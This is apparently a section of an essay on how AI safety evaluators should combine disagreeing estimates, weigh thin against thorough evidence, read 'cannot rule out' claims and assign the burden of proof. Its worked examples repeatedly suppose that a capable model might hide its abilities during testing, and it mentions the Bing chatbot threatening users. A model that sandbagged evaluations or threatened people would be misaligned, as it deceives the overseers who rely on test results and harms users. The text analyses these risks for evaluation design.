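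If the reviewers saw the same evidence, their agreement isn't further evidence, so the combined figure should lie between their two estimates. If they saw independent evidence, the combined figure can be higher than either estimate. In the last row, multiplying the odds would have counted the shared prior twice.

The choice between the two kinds of average matters most when one reviewer is nearly certain. If one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 100,000, averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 20, while averaging the log odds gives about 1 in 950. Averaging the probabilities suits a reader who thinks either reviewer could be correct and can't tell which. Averaging the log odds gives more influence to extreme estimates, which is reasonable only if the reviewer has good grounds for them.

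For A and B, the plain average applies to the quantity they dispute. Their estimates of 0.45 and 0.018 average 0.234, so the combined likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.234, or 3.8. Averaging their likelihood ratios instead would give 26, which greatly overstates the evidence if A has an even chance of being right.

Averaging the ends of ranges can be even worse. In an example from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Combining their full probability distributions instead gives a range from about 0 to 11, which preserves the disagreement. IDEA recommends averaging, which is simpler, but *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the evidence as mixed on whether averaging performs as well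 as combining distributions.

### When to publish a dissent

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, in which most of them judged that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them, but it considered the evidence for a comprehensive programme "inadequate to support such a judgment". It also thought the aluminium tubes that other agencies cited as evidence were probably not meant for enriching uranium.

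The bureau was mainly disputing the strength of the evidence, and an average of the agencies' views would have hidden its reasons. After the invasion, inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted the programme. The public version of the estimate, released that October, left out the bureau's dissent, which the government declassified only in July 2003. A lack of dissent also does not show that a judgement is sound. The bureau recorded no comparable objection to the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

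A 2002 EU regulation on food law requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for differences between its scientific opinions and those of similar bodies. When it finds one, it must contact the other body to make sure that both have all the relevant information. If a substantial disagreement with another EU agency remains, the two must resolve it or publish a joint document that explains the contested points and the uncertainties in the data.

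EFSA used this procedure in 2023, when it cut its safe daily limit for bisphenol A, a chemical in some food packaging, by a factor of 20,000. The European Medicines Agency disagreed. Their joint document traced much of the dispute to EFSA's reliance on a change in certain immune cells in mice. The medicines agency thought nobody had shown that this change causes harm. Readers could therefore see what kind of study might settle the dispute.

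There is still a good case for a single agreed verdict. An executive has to make one decision and may be unable to judge which reviewer is right. Pooled estimates tend to be more accurate than individual ones. A company that receives two opinions can act on the more convenient one. Published dissent can also give a false impression of balance if one reviewer in fifteen gets as much space as the other fourteen.

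Reviewers who have to agree may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign. A single figure also doesn't show how much they disagreed. A figure of 75 per cent could mean that both reviewers chose 75, or that one chose 51 and the other 99. The IPCC at least rates agreement separately from evidence, and METR's reviews label each objection by its importance.

A report can give both a pooled figure and a dissent. Reviewers can reasonably merge small differences into a range. They should record a disagreement separately if it remains after discussion and could change the decision, or if it depends on evidence that only some of them saw. The report should state how many reviewers hold each view, which addresses most of the concern about false balance.

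### What a disagreement entry should contain

An entry in an evaluation report needs to let someone who wasn't in the room see what the dispute is about and how to resolve it. It should contain:

- the exact claim, and whether the reviewers disagree about the direction of the evidence, its strength, the prior, the meaning of the claim or the proof required
- how many reviewers hold each view, what evidence each saw, and any ties to the developer
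- each side's figures before and after discussion, with the main reason for them
- the pooled figure, if there is one, and the rule that produced it
- what result would settle the dispute, who will look for it and by when

For the two reviewers at the start of this section, the entry might be:

> The claim is that the model can't break into a company network unaided. Two reviewers, neither with ties to the developer, saw the same test results and agree that they favour the claim, but disagree about how strongly. Reviewer A gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and Reviewer B gives 50, and discussion changed neither figure. Both think a model without the ability would score this low 90 per cent of the time. A thinks a model with the ability would score that low 45 per cent of the time, mainly because it might hide what it can do, while B thinks it would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. From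 a prior of 50 per cent, the claim is 67 per cent likely on A's figures and 98 per cent likely on B's. Averaging their probabilities for a capable model gives a ratio of 3.8 and a probability of 79 per cent. By 1 March, the evaluation team will train a copy of the model on similar tasks and test it again. A will move to B's figure if the score stays low, and both will withdraw their support for the claim if it rises above the threshold.

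## How the strength of evidence should affect a decision

An executive who reads the entry on the network-attack claim must decide whether to release the model or hold it back. If she has to make a final choice today, only the probabilities and the losses matter under standard Bayesian decision theory, so she can use the pooled figure, a 79 per cent probability that the model lacks the ability. But the entry also lists a retest due by 1 March. Whether she should wait for it depends on how far the result could move the 79 per cent.

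### When a further test is worth running

Suppose deploying a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, in whatever unit the company uses, and holding any model back causes a loss of 2. If the probability that a model is dangerous is *p*, the average loss from deploying it is 100*p*, so the company should deploy when *p* is below 2 per cent.

Suppose two reports both put the probability at 1 per cent. The thin report is based on a few quick tests. One further test would have a 90 per cent chance of lowering its estimate to 0 and a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 10 per cent. The thorough report is based on months of work, and a further test could only move its estimate to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent.

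| | Thin report | Thorough report |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of deciding now | 1 | 1 |
| Choice after a further test | Deploy at 0%, hold back at 10% | Deploy whatever the result |
| Average cost with the test | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1 |
| Value of the test | 0.8 | 0 |

A company that must decide today should deploy in both cases. If it can wait and has the thin report, it should run the test as long as the test's expense and the delay together lose it no more than 0.8. If it has the thorough report, the test is worth nothing to it. So a probability's resilience to new evidence matters to a Bayesian deciding whether to gather more.

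The test in the thin report is very good. The numbers imply that it catches every dangerous model and gives a false alarm for one safe model in 11. If a dangerous model had a one in five chance of hiding its ability, the value of the test would drop to about 0.6. A weak enough test is worth nothing, because the decision changes only if the probability rises from 1 per cent to more than 2 per cent, which takes a likelihood ratio of just over 2 in favour of danger. A test whose most worrying result has a ratio of 1.5 can't change the decision on its own, though it could if the probability started at 1.9 per cent.

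The company must also be prepared to act on the result. If managers would explain away a bad result and deploy anyway, the average cost with the test is still 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the money spent on the test is wasted.

Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average, by the decision-maker's own lights. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the utility of action *j* when the test gives result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. Someone who decides without the test picks one action and adds up its utility over all the results. Someone who waits can pick the best action for each result. Since she could always pick the same action every time, she can't do worse:

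Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the test result, as with the thorough report. The proof assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

The theorem partly answers a question that Keynes called "highly perplexing": if two probabilities are equal, should we prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge? Torsell recounts that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached much the same result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. All three explain why we should want more evidence before acting, but none gives a reason to treat the thin and thorough reports differently once there is no time left for testing.

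### Ellsberg's urns

Many people's choices show that they think there is such a reason. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns like Keynes's, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown proportion. Most people offered $100 for drawing a red ball would rather draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when the prize is for black. No probabilities fit both choices, because red and black would each need a chance below 50 per cent in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

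His other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on "red" to one on "black", but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both. Under the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which underpin Bayesian decision theory, adding the same prize to both bets should not reverse a preference. When Ellsberg last tested him, Savage himself wanted to stand by choices that violated these axioms.

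Ellsberg explained these choices by ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information behind a probability. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the evidence conflicts. According to Ellsberg, many people facing high ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, even though they don't expect the worst.

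### Hill's rule: higher stakes, more confidence

In *Confidence and decision*, the economist and philosopher Brian Hill (2013) proposes a rule that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence a belief needs before it may play a role. He imagines a governor who approves a factory because experts put the chance of its fumes reaching nearby farms at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor then considers a genetically modified crop for the same site. The pollen has the same chance of reaching the farms, but the benefits and harms are both a thousand times larger. A Bayesian who approved the factory should also approve the crop. But the governor hesitates because he isn't sure enough of the experts' figure to rely on it when so much is at stake.

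Hill gives a numerical example using an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet pays $10,000 if the ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If he trusts his advisers, the bet is worth at least $9,989.90 on average. If he relies only on what he knows for certain, it could be worth as little as −$100. Under Hill's rule, he may trust his advisers and accept the small bet, but rely only on what he knows for certain and refuse the bet when both amounts are a thousand times larger.

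The rule uses nested probability ranges, like those in the glacier example from climate assessment, with wider ranges for higher stakes. In the version that Hill studies most closely, the decision-maker judges each option by its worst average result within the range. He suggests that people who use statistics could similarly use 90 per cent confidence intervals when the stakes are low and 99 per cent intervals when they are high.

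When the stakes are high, the rule leads to different decisions for the two reports. Suppose the thin report leaves the company highly confident only that the probability of danger is between 0 and 10 per cent, while the thorough report narrows that range to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. Deploying the model on the thin report could bring an expected loss of 10, so the company holds it back and accepts a loss of 2. Deploying on the thorough report would bring an expected loss of at most 1.2, so the company deploys. If every loss were a thousand times smaller, the company might accept either report's figure of 1 per cent and deploy both models.

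Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, uses a medical case to defend letting the strength of evidence affect a decision. A doctor thinks each of two patients has a two in three chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment, but one patient's tests all agree while the other's conflict. A Bayesian must recommend the same treatment for both. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable to be more cautious with the patient whose tests conflict.

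### The Bayesian reply

If the figure of 1 per cent is well calibrated, a company would lose more by holding back models with thin reports than by deploying them. Deploying a thousand such models would lose it about 1,000 on average, while holding them all back would lose it 2,000.

Bayesians also object that people who choose as Ellsberg described will sometimes refuse free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that accepting these choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, including aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. In the example of the urn with three colours, suppose that someone who judges every bet by its worst case has chosen "black or yellow", with its known chance of 2/3. A friend offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow and let her choose again. If it isn't,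 red has at least a 1/3 chance and black might have none, so she will switch to red. She can foresee that accepting the offer will leave her with "red or yellow", the bet she likes less, so she would pay him not to tell her.

An executive who reasoned this way might decline a free test of her model, an awkward result for a rule meant to encourage caution. *Can free evidence be bad?* confirms that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision rules it considers. Defenders answer that the information is still valuable, and that the person would be paying for the ability to stick to her original plan. That explains her behaviour, but it should still worry a safety manager.

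A weaker, older objection from Bayesians is that anyone whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Hill points out that this argument assumes a person must have one price at which she would both buy and sell any bet, whatever the stakes. Someone who knows only that at least 10 of 100 balls are black and at least 20 are white might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if a ball drawn at random is black, and sell it for no less than $800,000. She isn't obviously irrational, and she can't be led into a sure loss so easily.

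Much of the disagreement goes away when the executive is reading somebody else's figure, which is the usual case in AI evaluation. The probability that matters is her own, and it has to allow for the chance that the analysis is bad. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the thin report is worthless, in which case she would put the danger at 30 per cent. Her probability is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2.5%

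which is over the threshold, so she holds the model back without any special rule about confidence. When the threshold is as low as 2 per cent, a small doubt about the quality of the evidence can reverse the decision. If she has already made that allowance and can gather nothing more, the Bayesian answer seems right. Hill's rule is more appealing for someone who can't turn her doubts into numbers, although she still has to choose her ranges and decide how wide a range the stakes call for.

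For corporate governance, *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a version of the rule in which an organisation should take an action only if its confidence that the evidence warrants that action exceeds a threshold. The organisation sets the threshold in advance, and higher stakes require a higher threshold. The paper describes two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94 per cent accurate. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout and records every case in which doctors overrule it. The other simply let doctors use it and has only the accuracy figure. The paper concludes that only the first hospital can defend a high-confidence decision to deploy the model.

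Their rule doesn't settle what to do when the organisation lacks enough confidence either to deploy or to hold back. They suggest deferring the decision or adding controls. But deferring leaves an existing model in use and a new one unreleased, so the outcome depends on which course is the default.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

AI developers increasingly default to caution when their tests can't settle a question. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that the model could do so. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI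 later gave other models the same precautionary rating.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of capability, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it described Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

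As in the International AI Safety Report, "cannot rule out" means only that the evidence that an ability is absent is too weak to meet some standard. Someone who read only the August statement couldn't have known whether the September designation confirmed or reversed what OpenAI's evidence already suggested.

Suppose "rule out" means bringing the probability below 2 per cent, and the developer starts at 25 per cent. The developer can also deploy with safeguards that cost 0.5 and prevent 90 per cent of the harm.

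| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for "has the ability" | Probability that it has the ability | Ruled out? | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low score on a good test | 1/10 | 3% | No | Deploy with safeguards |
| No useful test | 1 | 25% | No | Hold back |
| A high score | 4.5 | 60% | No | Hold back |

The developer could truthfully write "we cannot rule out the ability" in all three cases. With these losses, safeguards are the best choice when the probability is between about 0.6 and 15 per cent. A precautionary rating is therefore often sensible and is not an admission that the model is dangerous. But a reader who knows only that the developer couldn't rule out an ability and added safeguards can't judge whether the safeguards were enough.

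The phrase "ruled out" also needs a stated probability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' safety policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Without a stated tolerance, one company may say it has ruled out an ability when there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has it, while another says it can't rule the ability out at 1 per cent.

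A developer could fix both problems in one sentence: "Our tests slightly favour the claim that the model lacks this ability, but we still think there is about a 10 per cent chance that the model has it, and we release models without extra safeguards only if that chance is no more than 2 per cent."

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is weak. If critics bear it, a developer may release a model until someone shows it is dangerous. If the developer bears it, the model needs safeguards or stays unreleased until the developer shows it is safe enough.

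The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they may otherwise have too little incentive to test. In the earlier example, the further test was worth 0.8 because a bad result would have led the company to hold the model back. Now suppose the company bears only a tenth of the harm and other people bear the rest. After a bad result, the company loses 1 on average by deploying and 2 by holding the model back, so it would deploy anyway. The test is then worth nothing to the company and 0.8 to everyone together. If untested models also count as safe, the company has another reason not to test.

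Developers also control access to much of the evidence and may prefer not to write it down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opponent in court. It also notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

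Opponents reply that nobody can prove a negative, so the rule could never be satisfied. They are right if "prove" means reducing the probability to zero, since no number of clean runs can do that. Even a modest standard can be impossible to meet. Lowering the probability that a model has an ability from 25 per cent to below 2 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 16 in favour of the model lacking it. If there is a one in five chance that a capable model would hide its ability, the ratio can't exceed 5, and the probability stays above 6 per cent.

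But stating the standard as a number shows the developer what would satisfy it. Here, the developer would need low scores on good tests, as well as evidence, perhaps from further training on similar tasks, that brings the chance of hiding below about 6 per cent. A developer that couldn't provide this could still deploy with safeguards, which are the best option at 6 per cent. So the charge, though fair against a rule that demands certainty and otherwise prohibits deployment, has much less force against a rule with a stated tolerance and a graded response.

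A developer who starts with a probability of 1 per cent has met the 2 per cent standard before running any tests. A regulator that wants developers to meet the burden with evidence from tests would have to set the starting probability itself or specify the likelihood ratio it expects from the tests.

### The dispute over evidence standards in AI policy

Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to regulate. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood what risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet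 a high standard.

Casper and colleagues object that such a standard favours risks that are easy to measure and have happened before. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before it broke up on the tenth. By the formula for clean runs, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, so the record was not strong evidence of safety. They also show that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research while the harm continued. That history doesn't make today's calls for research wrong. But an industry would probably ask for more evidence whether or not its product was dangerous, so a legislator can learn very little about the risk from the request itself.

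Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such process measures. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments in February 2025.

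This argument applies the case for a further test to legislation, under the same conditions: the information must be able to change a later decision and be worth its cost. Casper and colleagues argue that the burden is light because leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They judge the cost of making some companies register unnecessarily to be practically negligible. That is plausible for registration but less obviously so for all 15 measures together, and they don't estimate the total. They respond to the worry that reporting rules will lead to heavier ones by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

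A defender of the article by Bommasani and his co-authors can reply that it sets its high standard only for highly committal policy, and that a duty to report incidents hardly qualifies. In 2025 the same group and three others argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, so the two sides are now close on process rules.

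They still differ over how much evidence should justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. A single high standard for all such rules would be a mistake, because the right standard depends on the losses. In the example of the two reports, holding a model back is the better choice once the probability of danger passes 2 per cent. A probability of 3 per cent is not proof of danger, so a legislator who waited for proof would let the company deploy the model when holding it back was the better choice. If the loss from holding a model back were 60 instead of 2, the same legislator should let the company deploy at any probability below 60 per cent, even if the evidence of danger were strong.
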